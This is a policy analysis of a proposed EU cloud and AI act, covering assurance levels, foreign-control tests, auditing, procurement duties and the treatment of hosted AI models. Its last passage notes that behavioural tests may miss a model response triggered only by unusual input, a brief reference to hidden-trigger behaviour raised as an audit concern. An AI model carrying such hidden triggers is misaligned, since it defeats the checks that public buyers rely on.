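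Alternatively, the EU company might install the American software on its own servers and run it with its own staff. It could then aim for level 3 if its employees were EU citizens, the American supplier opened the security-relevant code to an auditor, and the agreement between the two companies did not amount to control. The supplier's cooperation might be the hardest to get, since source code is among a software company's most valuable secrets. If the software regularly checked its licence with the supplier's computers, the EU company would also have to make sure that a failed check could not lock the ministry out. It still could not reach level 4, because the American company would decide how the software developed.

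An EU bidder that uses open-source software, owns its servers and is staffed by EU citizens has the shortest route to level 3, because it has no foreign parent company and no supplier that could refuse a source code audit. It would still have to pay for the security certificate and the audit, document its components and prepare alternatives. These requirements are a greater burden for a small company than for a large one.

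The company's chances at level 4 would depend on the components underneath the mail program, such as the operating system, database and spam filter. If an American foundation hosted the database project, the company would pass only if the auditor accepted that it could maintain its own version of the database.

If the company rented its servers from Amazon's European subsidiary, Amazon would be a subcontractor under foreign control, and the service would normally reach level 2 at best, even with open-source code. The company might argue that Amazon falls outside the narrower definition of a subcontractor at level 3 because the company encrypts all the mail and Amazon therefore never needs access to sensitive information, and Annex II does not rule out that argument.

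## How foreign control is tested and who grants recognition

A cloud service cannot reach level 3 if a foreign state or company controls the provider, unless the European Commission has approved the country concerned. The definition of "control" therefore determines which companies can compete for the more sensitive public work. The Commission took its definition from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 establishing the European Defence Fund* (2021), the law that created the EU's fund for military research. The regulation defines control as the "ability to exercise a decisive influence on a legal entity", directly or through other companies.

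### What counts as control

The definition of foreign control sets no percentage, whereas France's SecNumCloud certificate has fixed limits on foreign shareholdings, which anyone with a share register can check. Under the proposal, a foreign investor with 20% of a company might have control while one with 45% might not, depending on the rights that come with the shares. A company could not pass this test just by selling a few shares, but the result would be harder to predict than under fixed limits.

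EU officials already apply the definition to companies that seek money from the defence fund. In *Ownership control assessment*, a tutorial for applicants, Tsocheva (2023) explains that the influence must concern strategic business decisions, such as appointing senior managers or setting the budget. An owner that could influence these decisions has control even if it never does so. Owners can also share control, so officials treat a company as foreign-controlled if a strategic decision needs the consent of both an EU shareholder and a foreign one.

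In Annex III, the European Commission sets out nearly the same steps for those auditing cloud providers. Auditors would trace all shareholders up to the ultimate owners, identify the bodies that take strategic decisions, and find out who can appoint or remove the members of those bodies. They would then check what majority each decision needs and whether any shareholder can block it.

The provider would have to list every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, and any special rights, such as a veto over share sales or an option to buy more shares. EU Grants' *Ownership control declaration* (2023), a form for applicants for EU funding, uses the same 5% threshold and a very similar list of rights. The threshold only determines what a provider must disclose, and a shareholder who meets it does not necessarily have control.

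Contracts and loans can also give control over a provider. Under Annex III, a commercial relationship counts as control if it lasts a very long time and gives as much power over management and resources as owning shares would. The annex gives the example of a very important long-term supply agreement, or credit from a software maker, "coupled with structural links". A financial link counts if the provider depends on someone who could use that dependence to obtain concessions in strategic areas. A European company that resells American software under an ordinary licence would probably pass, however much it needed the software. It might fail if the American supplier also owned shares in it and had lent it money.

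The Commission took its definition of control from the fund but did not adopt the fund's definition of a foreign company. Under the fund's rules, a company established in the EU still counts as foreign if its executive management is based in a non-associated country. The cloud criteria refer only to a third country or "a legal entity established in a third-country". A holding company registered in Dublin but run from Texas might therefore count as European, although auditors should ask where the group has its headquarters and managers.

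The criteria don't mention individuals either. An American citizen who personally owned a German cloud company would be neither a third country nor a legal entity, yet Tsocheva treats the nationality of the ultimate owners, who are usually people, as decisive. Legislators could close both gaps with a short addition to the definitions.

### A foreign shareholder with a veto

Suppose a family owns 60% of a Belgian cloud company and an American software company owns the other 40%. The family appoints three of the five directors and wins every ordinary vote. However, the cloud company's articles of association require 75% of shareholders' votes to approve the budget, the business plan and the choice of chief executive. The American company can therefore block any of these decisions, although it cannot make them alone.

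On Tsocheva's account, this is joint control, so the company could reach level 2 at most unless the Commission approved the United States.

The shareholders could change the articles so that the 75% majority applied only to issuing new shares or closing the company. Such rights protect an investment without giving the investor a say in how managers run the business, so an auditor would probably find that the family alone had control. The American company could keep its 40%. Moving the shares to a subsidiary in Luxembourg would not help, because the auditor would trace the subsidiary's ownership to its parent.

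Giving up the veto might not be enough if thousands of small investors held the 60% instead of one family. If the shareholders at a general meeting represented only 70% of the votes, the American company's 40% would be 57% of the votes cast, and it could choose the board alone. Officials checking applicants for the defence fund can request attendance lists from shareholder meetings, which would reveal this. Annex III does not mention attendance lists, but it lets auditors ask for anything else they need.

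A loan could also change the result. If the American shareholder had lent the company most of its working capital and could demand repayment at short notice, it might get its way on the budget without a veto. The auditor would have to judge how much the company depended on the loan, and competent auditors could disagree.

The defence fund would be more flexible with the Belgian company, because a foreign-controlled company can take part if its member state approves guarantees that the owner will not restrict the work or gain access to sensitive information. The Commission copied much of this wording into the cloud criteria, but under those criteria safeguards alone would not get the company past level 2. The company might therefore qualify for EU-funded military research but be unable to offer a level 3 cloud.

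### From self-assessment or audit to recognition

Simmons & Simmons note that a company could operate a cloud in the EU without recognition, but would need it to meet the requirements of public customers. Recognition applies to a particular service, so one company could offer services at several levels.

The provider would apply to the authority in the member state of its main establishment. The proposal defines main establishment as the head office or registered office from which the provider exercises its main financial functions and operational control. This definition fits a Belgian company with one office better than a subsidiary whose operational decisions come from Seattle.

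For level 1, the provider assesses its own service, publishes a statement of conformity and sends it to the authority with the evidence. If the provider is a small or medium-sized company, its statement is valid throughout the EU without a decision by an authority. A hyperscaler's subsidiary could not use this shortcut, because the EU's definition of such companies takes the whole group into account.

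The shortcut spares small firms a procedure they cannot easily afford. But it also lets a small foreign-controlled company vouch for its home country's rules on reporting software flaws without anyone checking first. It is also unclear how these services would get into the public register, since the authority that recognises a service is supposed to enter it, and no authority has recognised these.

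For levels 2 to 4, the provider hires an independent auditor at its own expense and gives it access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor writes a report with a positive or negative opinion. A negative opinion comes with recommendations and a timetable for fixing the problems. The provider can apply for recognition only with a positive opinion.

The authority then has 60 days to assess the evidence. It can reject the application, after giving the provider 30 days to comment, or ask for more information, which normally pauses the 60-day period for no more than 30 days. If it is satisfied, it sends a draft decision and the evidence to the authorities of the other member states, which have 60 days to respond. If none of them objects or asks for clarification, the service gains recognition throughout the EU. The process could take about four months after the audit.

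An authority that thinks the service falls short can submit a reasoned objection. The evaluating authority must then drop its draft or stand by it. If it keeps the draft, the objecting authority can refer the case to the Commission, which makes a binding decision. Article 17 sets no deadline for that decision. It also gives a rejected provider no way to take its case to the Commission, so the provider would have to go to court.

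### Yearly reviews, changes of owner and penalties

The Commission would run a public online register of recognised services, where withdrawals would stay visible for five years. Every year, providers at levels 2 to 4 would have to submit their audit report to the same auditor or another one for review. Level 1 would have no yearly review.

Between reviews, a provider must report as soon as possible any change that might affect its recognition. This duty would cover events such as the planned sale of Solvinity to Kyndryl. If an American company bought a Dutch provider with level 3 recognition, the provider would have to report the change, the auditor would reconsider its opinion, and the Dutch authority could withdraw the recognition.

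The authority would have to inform its counterparts and the Commission, but Article 23 does not require anyone to tell customers. A ministry might find out from the register. The rules on recognition also do not specify what happens to the ministry's contract, so a careful buyer would include a right to end it and to get help moving its data.

Authorities could inspect premises, order a provider to stop an infringement and impose fines. Each member state would set its own penalties, taking into account factors such as the seriousness of the infringement and the provider's turnover in the EU. The proposal sets no minimum or maximum fine, so the same false statement could lead to a much larger fine in one country than in another.

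Customers could also seek compensation for damage caused by a provider's infringement. That might work well after a service interruption, when a hospital can add up its losses. It would be a poor remedy for a government whose files had reached a foreign intelligence service, because the government might never find out and could hardly measure the harm in money.

### Who checks the auditor and the authority

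A provider that chooses and pays its auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one, and auditors who want work have a reason not to seem strict. The independence rules address part of this problem by banning fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor also must not have sold the provider other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for the next 12.

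The auditor must also not have audited the provider under these rules in the previous ten years. This makes it harder for auditors to win repeat business by being lenient, but the rule may be a drafting error. Read literally, it would require a provider to find a new auditor each time it launched another service, which is hard to reconcile with letting the same auditor carry out the yearly review. The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms with similar audit rules, excludes auditors only after more than ten consecutive years. The Commission probably meant something similar, since it calls the requirement "firm rotation" in a recital.

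The auditors' competence may be a bigger difficulty. They must have proven expertise in auditing cloud services, but the control test is largely a matter of company law. For the defence fund, public officials carry out the test. The proposal sets up no licensing system for cloud auditors, and its article on penalties covers infringements by providers, so an auditor that approved a weak application would mainly risk its reputation. The best safeguard is that the national authority receives all the evidence along with the auditor's opinion and can reach its own conclusion.

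The authority that decides an application carries a heavy burden, because its decision counts in all 27 member states. Microsoft and Google have their European headquarters in Ireland, and Amazon's is in Luxembourg, so two small countries might handle some of the most important applications. A government could be reluctant to upset a large employer. Elsewhere, an authority might be too generous to a national company that it hoped would replace the American providers.

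Other authorities have most influence before recognition, when a single objection can bring a case to the Commission. But they would have to study every file within 60 days, and not responding counts as consent. Sharing the evidence so widely also increases the risk of theft, and the files could include shareholder agreements and diagrams of the networks that hold government data.

Other national authorities and the Commission have weaker powers after a service is recognised. If the Spanish authority suspected that a service recognised in Ireland no longer qualified, it could ask the Irish authority to investigate, as could the Commission. The Irish authority would have to reply within two months with its assessment and any measures it had taken or planned. However, only the Irish authority could enforce the rules, and the Commission could no longer settle the disagreement with a binding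 decision. This is a serious gap, because a service's owner or the relevant foreign law can change years after recognition. Legislators could close it by letting the Commission make binding decisions in these disputes too.

### Associated third countries

Article 18 would let the European Commission approve countries whose companies could be audited for level 3. A country would have to meet all six conditions:

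- The EU has adopted an adequacy decision for it, which means that the Commission considers its protection of personal data essentially equivalent to the EU's.
- It has no powers over the provider that conflict with the EU's Data Act on access to non-personal data. The Data Act accepts foreign orders based on an international agreement, or on a legal system with certain safeguards, such as court review.
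- It cannot force the provider to interrupt or degrade a service, or to apply sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law.
- It does not impede the provider's supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its market is open to EU cloud providers.
- It gives EU-controlled providers equivalent access to its public contracts for cloud services.

The last two conditions concern trade more than security. A country with excellent safeguards would fail if it reserved its public contracts for its own companies. These conditions give the EU something to bargain with, but they are harder to justify as protection of public order.

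The condition on interruptions could exclude almost every country if the Commission read it literally, since most governments can order companies to suspend a service in some emergencies. A recital is more flexible and refers to "specific safeguards" that remove the risk of disruption. The number of countries that qualify may depend on which wording prevails.

The United States has an adequacy decision, but it covers only companies certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a limit the Commission would have to consider. A transatlantic agreement on access to data might help with the second condition, but it would not stop the US government from imposing sanctions like those on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. American companies are therefore unlikely to reach level 3 without a change in American law or a very generous reading of Article 18.

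The United Kingdom is a more plausible candidate. In wired-gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* (2026), the British trade association techUK urges the government to seek recognition as a trusted partner, citing the existing adequacy decision and close security cooperation with the EU. techUK represents companies that would benefit. Adequacy meets only the first condition, and the Commission would also have to examine Britain's own sanctions and surveillance powers. Switzerland, Japan and South Korea also have adequacy decisions and could be considered on that basis, but the proposal names no candidates.

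Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein apply the EU's data-protection law themselves and so have no adequacy decision, which means they could not meet the first condition as written. They might instead join the system through the European Economic Area, since the Commission has marked the proposal as relevant to it. The law establishing the defence fund avoids this problem by naming them, along with Ukraine, as associated countries.

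The Commission would need the support of a committee of national representatives to approve a country, and it could refuse a country that met every condition. Approval would not guarantee recognition for that country's companies, since each would still have to pass the audit. If an approved country later stopped meeting the conditions, the Commission would have to amend, suspend or repeal the approval. Article 18 provides no transition period for customers of the affected providers.

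Annex II cites Article 19 as the basis for these approvals, but that article deals with self-assessment. This appears to be a drafting error. The proposal also has two articles numbered 44 and none numbered 45, although several provisions refer to Article 45 for delegated acts.

### How the Commission could change the rules

The Commission could adopt delegated acts on the criteria in Annex II, the evidence in Annex III and the conduct of audits, including auditors' technical competence, their methods and the form of their reports. It would have to consult experts from the member states first. Parliament and the Council would then have two months to object, and either could extend that period by three months. If neither objected, the act would take effect. Either institution could also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts.

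The definition of control is in Article 2, so the Commission could not change it by delegated act. It could still change how auditors test for control, for example by lowering the 5% disclosure threshold. It could also try to change the consequences of foreign control, such as whether a foreign-controlled company can reach level 2, by amending Annex II. The Commission has a good case for flexibility on audit methods, which will need updating more often than Parliament and the Council can pass new laws. Its case is weaker for ownership conditions, which were the main point of dispute over EUCS. Legislators could move those conditions into the articles and leave the technical details to the Commission.

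New criteria could also affect services that already have recognition, because the yearly review checks them against the criteria that apply at the time.

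## Which public bodies must use which level

Article 29 of the European Commission's proposal would require each government to decide which public activities need level 2, 3 or 4. Article 30 would require bodies that carry out those activities to buy cloud services at those higher levels, and all other bodies to buy at level 1 or above. Neither article would affect a body that runs its software on its own servers, because it buys no cloud service.

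### How governments would sort public activities

Each member state would have to carry out a risk assessment within a year of the law entering into force, and again every two years or whenever necessary. EU institutions and agencies would assess their own activities. If they share a task with a member state, as they do in guarding external borders, both sides would have to consider a joint assessment.

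The government would first list the public activities that use or will use cloud services and that "contribute to the preservation of public order". Each activity must also belong to a field named in Article 29. Many of these fields come from the two annexes of NIS2. Annex I contains the sectors of high criticality, such as energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water and public administration. Annex II adds other important sectors, such as postal services, waste management, food and research. NIS2 largely excludes public bodies that work on defence or policing, so the proposal adds national security, internal security, external borders, defence, justice and law enforcement.

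These fields cover so much of the state that what qualifies depends mostly on the phrase "public order", which the proposal does not define. A transport authority, for instance, runs signals and sells tickets. A signal failure could plainly endanger people, but governments may well disagree about whether a week without ticket sales would disturb public order.

The government would then choose a level for each activity on its list. It would have to consider at least:

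- how sensitive, important and extensive the data is, and what risks its processing poses to people's rights
- the risk that a foreign state or company gains access to the data in breach of EU law, and what that would mean for public order
- the risk that the service fails, and what that would mean for public order.

Access can breach EU law even if the foreign state's own law requires it, so an American order could count.

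Article 29's list does not include price or availability. In its impact assessment, the European Commission writes that governments would have to consider "the reality of the supply market", so that they do not require services that nobody sells yet. Article 29 allows this because its list is only a minimum. But a government that chose level 2 because it could find no level 3 service would have to justify that choice under a test that concerns risk, not supply.

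### The common method and the power to overrule

The European Commission would set a common method for the assessments, with templates and further factors to consider. It would have to explain in the method how governments should use the highest level for their most critical activities, including defence. A committee of national representatives would vote on the method first. According to the recitals, the Commission should also publish guidance that matches levels to categories of information, and levels 3 and 4 should be secure enough for EU classified documents.

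Article 29 sets no deadline for the method, but governments would have only a year for their first assessments. They might have to start without the method, then revise their work when it appears.

A government could depart from the method, but it would have to report any departures when it sent its results to the Commission, within three months of the assessment. If the Commission found a level inappropriate or too weak to protect public order, it could set another, again after a vote by the national representatives. Agence Europe reported at the launch that the assessment would remain within the member states' competence, which is true of the first decision but not of any later change by the Commission.

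This power applies when the level that a government has "identified" for an activity is wrong. A government that wanted to avoid the cost of a higher level could leave the activity off its list, and the Commission would have no level to correct. The Commission could argue that leaving an activity at level 1 is also a choice of level, but the wording offers little support for that. The power also covers only the member states' assessments, so EU institutions would choose their own levels without a similar check.

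The proposal is also inconsistent about the procedure. Article 29 provides for an implementing act, on which national representatives vote, but a recital lists the same power among the delegated acts, which Parliament could block. The article would normally prevail. Parliament then could not veto a decision that, for example, moved a country's tax records from level 2 to level 3 and so excluded most American suppliers.

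### How much public activity would fall at each level

In its impact assessment, the European Commission estimates that 70% of public-sector use cases would need level 1, 20% level 2, 9% level 3 and 1% level 4. A use case is a task for which a body uses the cloud, such as payroll, so the percentages do not show how many public bodies, or how much of their spending, each level would cover.

The Commission bases the estimate partly on discussions with three public authorities, which represent about 200 contracting authorities in the sectors of NIS2's Annex I. That is about 3% of the 6,400 such public bodies that the Commission estimates exist in the EU. The 6,400 figure is itself rough. The Commission starts from 160,000 organisations under NIS2, uses a French figure to assume that 20% are essential entities in Annex I sectors, and then assumes that 20% of those are public.

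The other basis is a comparison with SecNumCloud, the French certificate. According to the Commission, the scheme's design allowed for 10% of public use cases needing more protection than the certificate offers. The certificate would suit between a fifth and a quarter of the rest, or 18% to 22.5% of the total. The Commission rounds this to 20% and assigns it to level 2. It assigns the 10% to levels 3 and 4, which leaves 70% for level 1. This calculation gives no basis for splitting the 10% into 9% and 1%.

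The match between SecNumCloud and level 2 is also questionable. The Commission matched them because the same kinds of provider could qualify for both, but SecNumCloud limits foreign shareholdings and level 2 does not. If governments decided that the use cases in this group needed European control, they would assign them to level 3, raising its share from 9% to 29%.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, gave negative opinions on the first two versions of the assessment for the proposed Act. In its second opinion, the board asked for a robust estimate of how many organisations the mandatory rules would affect (European Commission, *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion*, 2026). It approved the third version but still wanted a better discussion of how representative the percentages were.

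The estimate is best read as the European Commission's intention that most activities should face a low requirement and a few should face strict ones. It would not bind the governments that carry out the assessments. The Commission nevertheless applies the 10% to expected public spending on cloud services to calculate that levels 3 and 4 would be worth about €4.5 billion a year by 2030. This assumes that the average use case costs the same at every level, although a military network may cost far more than a staff calendar.

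### What public buyers could buy

Article 30 applies to contracting authorities, which include ministries, regions, towns and many of the bodies they finance or control, such as public hospitals and universities. A state-owned company that competes on commercial terms may fall outside this definition. The article also covers EU institutions and agencies.

The article covers cloud services that these bodies buy "for their exclusive use", a phrase that the European Commission does not explain. A university that shared a research cloud with a drug company might argue that the service was not for its exclusive use. If that argument succeeded, public bodies could avoid the rules by adding a private partner.

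A larger problem is that governments would classify activities under Article 29, but Article 30 imposes duties on whole bodies. It allows contracting authorities "whose activities have been identified" as contributing to public order to buy only services at level 2, 3 or 4. Read literally, this rule would require a body with one such activity to use at least level 2 for everything it does.

The literal reading would move much routine office work out of level 1, which would greatly change the estimated shares. The Commission seems not to want this result. In the impact assessment, it writes that the measure "targets critical use cases, not individual public authorities", and gives the example of a public water company. The company's payroll, billing and stock management could stay at level 1, while the systems that monitor the water and warn of incidents would need a higher level.

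Read literally, Article 30 is also too weak, because it requires a body to buy a service recognised at "level 2, 3 or 4" but does not expressly require the level assigned to that body in the risk assessment. A court that read only this sentence could let a body assigned to level 4 buy at level 2. A recital refers to "the appropriate level of assurance", which shows that the Commission meant the assigned level, and a few more words in the article would remove the doubt.

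### The three exceptions

A contracting authority could buy an unrecognised service "on an exceptional basis and where duly justified" in three situations. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) calls the exceptions to level 1 "very narrow", but that description fits some of the wording better than the rest.

One exception applies when no recognised service in the public register can supply what the body needs and no reasonable alternative exists. The body must not have caused the shortage by artificially narrowing its requirements. EU procurement law has similar wording for contracts that public buyers award without competition. A ministry might legitimately require a function that only Microsoft currently offers, but it could not simply specify a product that only Microsoft sells. The exception should narrow as more providers obtain recognition.

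Another exception applies when the body has held at least one similar tender within the previous year that attracted no suitable bids or participants. The proposal does not define "similar" or repeat the ban on artificially narrow requirements. A reluctant buyer could therefore offer too low a price or too short a deadline, wait for the tender to fail and then return to its old supplier. It would still have to justify the decision, and a competitor could challenge it in court.

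The exception for disproportionate cost may be the broadest. The European Commission gives no percentage and does not specify what the buyer should compare. The Net-Zero Industry Act, an EU law on clean technology, lets public buyers presume that a cost difference above 20% is disproportionate. Without such a figure, a wealthy ministry might accept a price 50% higher while a small town refused one 10% higher. National courts would have to develop a standard case by case.

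All three exceptions release the buyer from every level. A body that needs level 4 and finds no suitable service would not have to take the best level 3 service instead, although that would protect it better than an unrecognised one. Article 30 does not require the body to report the exception to the Commission or to limit the length of the contract, so a ministry could sign for several years because of a gap in the market that closed a few months later.

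### Existing contracts and the starting date

The law would enter into force 20 days after its publication and apply a year later. In its impact assessment, the European Commission notes that it has agreed with Parliament and the Council to finish negotiations by the end of 2027. It expects the rules to take effect in early 2029. The dates below assume that the law enters into force in January 2028 and that governments take all the time the law allows.

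| Step | Deadline in the proposal | Date on this assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Duties on public buyers begin** | One year after entry into force | January 2029 |
| **First risk assessments** | One year after entry into force | January 2029 |
| **Results sent to the Commission** | Three months after the assessment | April 2029 |
| **Move to a service at the required level** | No more than 12 months | January 2030, if the period starts with the assessment |
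| **Second risk assessments** | Two years after the first | January 2031 |

The duty to use the public register would begin in January 2029, which is also the deadline for member states to name the authorities that recognise services. Recognition could then take about four months after an audit, so the register might be almost empty when the duty began. Small providers could issue their own level 1 statements at once, but most other services would still be waiting for a decision. In those months, buyers would have to rely heavily on the exception for services that the register cannot supply. In the financial statement attached to the proposal, the European Commission mentions "notable exceptions" to the starting date for rules that need more time, but Article 48, which sets the date, contains none.

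The proposal has no general rule on contracts that public bodies signed before that date. For levels 2 to 4, Article 29 sets a deadline for changing services. If a risk assessment requires a move to another service, the member state would have to complete it within a "reasonable" period of at most 12 months, however long the contract still has to run. It would have to consider technical feasibility and continuity of service when setting the period, but could not exceed 12 months, even for a system that took years to build. Whether 12 months is realistic depends largely on the supply of alternatives.

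Article 29 does not specify when the 12 months begin. The date of the assessment is the natural starting point, but the body would presumably need a new period if the Commission later raised the level. The exceptions in Article 30 concern buying and do not mention the time limit, so a body that could find no suitable service would be allowed to buy an unrecognised one but, as the text is written, would still have a duty to move.

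It is less clear whether level 1 applies to existing contracts. Article 30 requires ordinary public bodies to "use" recognised services, whereas bodies with public order activities may "procure" only such services. If the difference in verbs is deliberate, a town with three years left on a contract for an unrecognised service would be in breach on the first day the rule applies, since the 12-month period covers only moves that follow from a risk assessment. But the article's opening words limit it to authorities that "procure" cloud services, which suggests the town could wait until its next purchase.

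The milder reading is more plausible, since it would be odd to give a police force a year to move and a town no time at all. That reading would also delay the effect of the rules, because public bodies could keep using unrecognised services well into the 2030s under long contracts signed in 2028. A framework agreement fixes terms for many later purchases, and the proposal does not settle whether an order placed in 2029 under an older agreement would count as a new purchase.

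Ending a contract early could also cost money. The EU's Data Act helps customers switch between cloud providers, but it still allows some penalties for leaving a fixed-term contract early. Public bodies that sign before the rules apply could protect themselves with a clause that lets them leave if a risk assessment requires it.

### Private companies in critical sectors

Article 31 extends part of the system to private organisations in the Annex I sectors of NIS2, such as banks, electricity companies and private hospitals. They "may" carry out assessments similar to the ones governments do, and the Commission may publish guidance for them. At first, no private company would have to carry out an assessment or buy a recognised service.

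The European Commission could adopt a delegated act requiring an assessment for private bodies in these sectors if it concluded, after consulting the member states, that "specific circumstances" made one necessary. The act could also specify the measures that companies must take to reduce the risks. Article 31 does not describe the circumstances or limit the measures. An electricity company, for example, might only have to keep a plan for changing providers, or it might have to use level 3.

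A delegated act that imposed a general duty on private companies to use European-controlled clouds could be challenged on the ground that so essential a matter must be decided in the legislation itself. Still, the power to adopt such acts is broad and covers companies that the rest of the buying rules do not, and businesses would have little basis for predicting its use.

The European Commission describes the private sector's role in different ways. In its impact assessment, it says it would "encourage" private companies to consider foreign control in the cybersecurity assessments they already carry out, but it also refers to a "new obligation" to pay attention to sovereignty. It estimates a cost of €486 million to €2.6 billion over ten years, based on 25,600 private organisations each spending 20 to 110 days on the work. That estimate counts every eligible company, so it fits a compulsory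 assessment better than the voluntary one in Article 31.

The rules might influence private buyers, even though they have no legal duty to follow them. The European Commission expects companies in regulated industries to copy the requirements of public bodies, as they have tended to before. For example, a bank might find a level 2 audit convenient when it has to show its supervisor that it manages its cloud risks.

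### A town library, a public hospital and a defence ministry

A town library that uses a cloud service for its catalogue, loans and staff email would probably fall under Level 1 in every member state. Libraries appear in neither annex of NIS2. The town that runs the library is a public administration, but NIS2 lists only central and regional government and lets each member state decide whether to include local authorities. Even in a country that includes them, lending books is unlikely to count as preserving public order. Reading habits are private, however, and data-protection law would still apply to loan records.

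The library would have to choose a recognised service the next time it buys one, or perhaps earlier if the duty to "use" such services covers existing contracts. An American supplier could still compete at this level. If no supplier of library software had obtained recognition, the library could rely on the exception for when no recognised service is available.

A national government's decision about the town hall could still affect the library. For example, the government might assign the town's population register to level 3. If the duty applies only to that activity, the town can keep the library on a cheaper level 1 service. If it applies to the whole contracting authority, the town needs at least level 2 for the library too, because the town is the legal buyer for both.

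A public hospital is in an Annex I sector, and *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, gives health as an example of a field with public order relevance. The government would still have to decide which of the hospital's activities qualify. Emergency admissions and patient records are strong candidates, since a long failure could lead to deaths, while appointment reminders and canteen orders are weak ones.

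The level a government chose for patient records would determine which providers could bid for the contract. One government might prioritise continuity of care and choose level 2, which would let an American-owned provider bid if it had the required safeguards. Another might be more concerned about foreign access to the records and require level 3, which would normally exclude that provider. Both could follow the same method and report their reasons, and the Commission would have to decide whether to overrule either.

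If the hospital's current service did not meet the required level, it would have up to 12 months to move its records. The exception for disproportionate cost might allow it to buy a service below that level, but it is unclear whether the exception would also suspend the deadline. A private hospital with equally sensitive records would have no such duties unless the Commission adopted a delegated act.

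A defence ministry is the clearest candidate for level 4, because the common method must explain how governments should use this highest level for critical defence activities. These would probably include military planning and communications. A government could leave the ministry's recruitment website and office furniture orders at level 1, although it is unclear whether the duty applies to each activity or to the whole ministry.

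The limits of EU power matter more for defence and national security than in the other cases. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states and allow them to withhold information if disclosure would harm their essential security interests. A government might therefore refuse to tell the Commission which military systems it had assigned to which level, and the Commission could hardly correct assignments it had not seen. Articles 29 and 30 cover defence and national security without an exemption, so a court might have to decide how far they can bind a ministry that objects.

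If no level 4 service could do the job, the ministry could run the system on its own servers, which is common for secret military data and falls outside the buying rules. It could also use an exception to buy from an unrecognised foreign provider. Article 30 would not prevent this, even for the systems the government had judged most in need of protection, provided the ministry could justify the decision.

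## How the rules treat AI systems and European content in tenders

Articles 29 and 30, which set out what public bodies must buy, cover cloud services and do not mention AI. But Article 1 lists a "sovereign cloud and artificial intelligence (AI) offer" among the law's purposes, and the financial statement includes the European Commission's aim that the most critical public tasks should run on sovereign cloud and AI services by 2035. How far the assurance levels apply to AI depends mostly on Recital 10, which counts remote use of a hosted AI system as a cloud service but excludes the system itself and its model.

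An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are learned in training and turn an input into an output. An AI system is a product built around a model, such as a chatbot with its interface, filters and record of past conversations. Under Recital 10, a company that sells a ministry access to a hosted chatbot needs recognition. If the ministry licenses the same chatbot and runs it on its own machines, no assurance level applies, whether the model is French, American or Chinese.

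### Who made the model and who hosts it

Suppose the ministry wants an assistant that summarises letters from the public. It could buy access to an American model from an EU provider, buy it directly from the model's American maker, or choose a European model that runs on an American cloud.

An EU provider that hosts an American model on its own servers counts as the cloud provider, so auditors would test its ownership, staff and data centres. It could aim for level 3 if it met the other criteria. This is easiest with an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and the American developer cannot switch off copies already on the provider's servers.

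Developers of the most capable American models usually keep the weights in-house or share them only with large American clouds. An EU company that offers such a model may therefore be forwarding the ministry's letters to an American company's servers. The American company would then be a foreign-controlled subcontractor that processes the letters, and the service could reach level 2 at most. The ministry would have to find out whether the EU company runs the model itself or forwards the letters, because the two services could look identical on the screen.

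If the ministry buys from the maker directly, the maker is the cloud provider. It would need a company and servers in the EU for level 1. For level 2, it would have to prevent its parent company and the US government from reading the letters or interrupting the service.

A case from June 2026 shows how hard that could be. According to *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, a briefing by the Irish law firm William Fry, the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide. The department did not publish the legal basis for the order, and Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding it expected to resolve.

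The order is better evidence of the risk of interruption than the case of the prosecutor's email account, because it covered every foreign national instead of one named official. But level 1, where the Commission expects most public uses to fall, has no criterion on interruptions by a foreign state, so a chatbot recognised at that level could have become unavailable in the same way.

At level 2, the provider would have had to show that it could not comply with such an order. It might have done so by giving the weights to a separate European operator that the parent could not overrule. However, the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, and a public body at level 2 may require EU citizens to run the service. The Commission's rules could thus require employees whom an American order would exclude.

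A European model on an American cloud gets no credit for its origin under the assurance levels. The American cloud company is the provider if the ministry buys from it directly, and a subcontractor if the ministry buys from the model's European maker. Either way, the service would normally reach level 2 at best. A provider of encrypted email might argue that its American host never needs access to sensitive information, but this is harder to argue for AI, because a model ordinarily has to process text in readable form. Some chips can shield the text while the model processes it, and an auditor would have to decide whether that was enough.

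Up to level 3, the host's nationality matters much more than the model's. That makes sense for protecting confidentiality, since the host handles the letters. It does less to protect continuity over several years, because an EU host running a downloaded American model still depends on the model's maker for better versions.

### Whether a model counts as software

An AI model's origin could matter at level 4, where no foreign company may have effective control over the software components. The European Commission does not specify in Annex II whether a model counts as a software component.

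One argument against including models is that the proposal's definition of software refers to computer code. Weights are numbers produced by training, not instructions written by a programmer, so they resemble data. Recital 10 also separates the model from the service, so a provider can argue that the model is not one of the service's software components.

The argument for including model weights is that the provider receives them as files and installs them, and that they largely determine what the product does. On this view, Recital 10 only clarifies that a company which merely licenses a model is not a cloud provider. It does not exempt anything a cloud provider chooses to run. A recital also cannot override the criteria in the annex.

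Excluding models would be inconsistent at level 4, because a small American program that formats dates could disqualify a defence ministry's cloud, while an American or Chinese model that drafts the ministry's threat assessments would not. Recital 10 also excludes whole AI systems, including their ordinary code. Since many office programs now have AI functions, a supplier might try to exempt an entire program from the software criteria by describing it as an AI system.

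Including models would create a different problem, because a model whose development an American company controls would seem to fail at level 4. The provider could answer that it has its own copy and can train it further, much as a software company can maintain its own version of an open-source program. But programmers can rewrite open-source code line by line, while a provider would need the original training data and a great deal of computing power to rebuild a model or fully trace why it behaves as it does.

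The same uncertainty affects levels 2 and 3, where providers must block harmful remote features in foreign software, have its security-relevant parts audited and prepare to replace it. An auditor can read the code that loads and runs a model, but would learn little from its billions of weights. Tests of the model's behaviour would reveal more, but could miss a response that only an unusual input triggers. Planning the replacement is more practical, since the ministry could try its letters on a second model in advance. It would still have to rewrite and recheck its instructions, because two models seldom respond identically.

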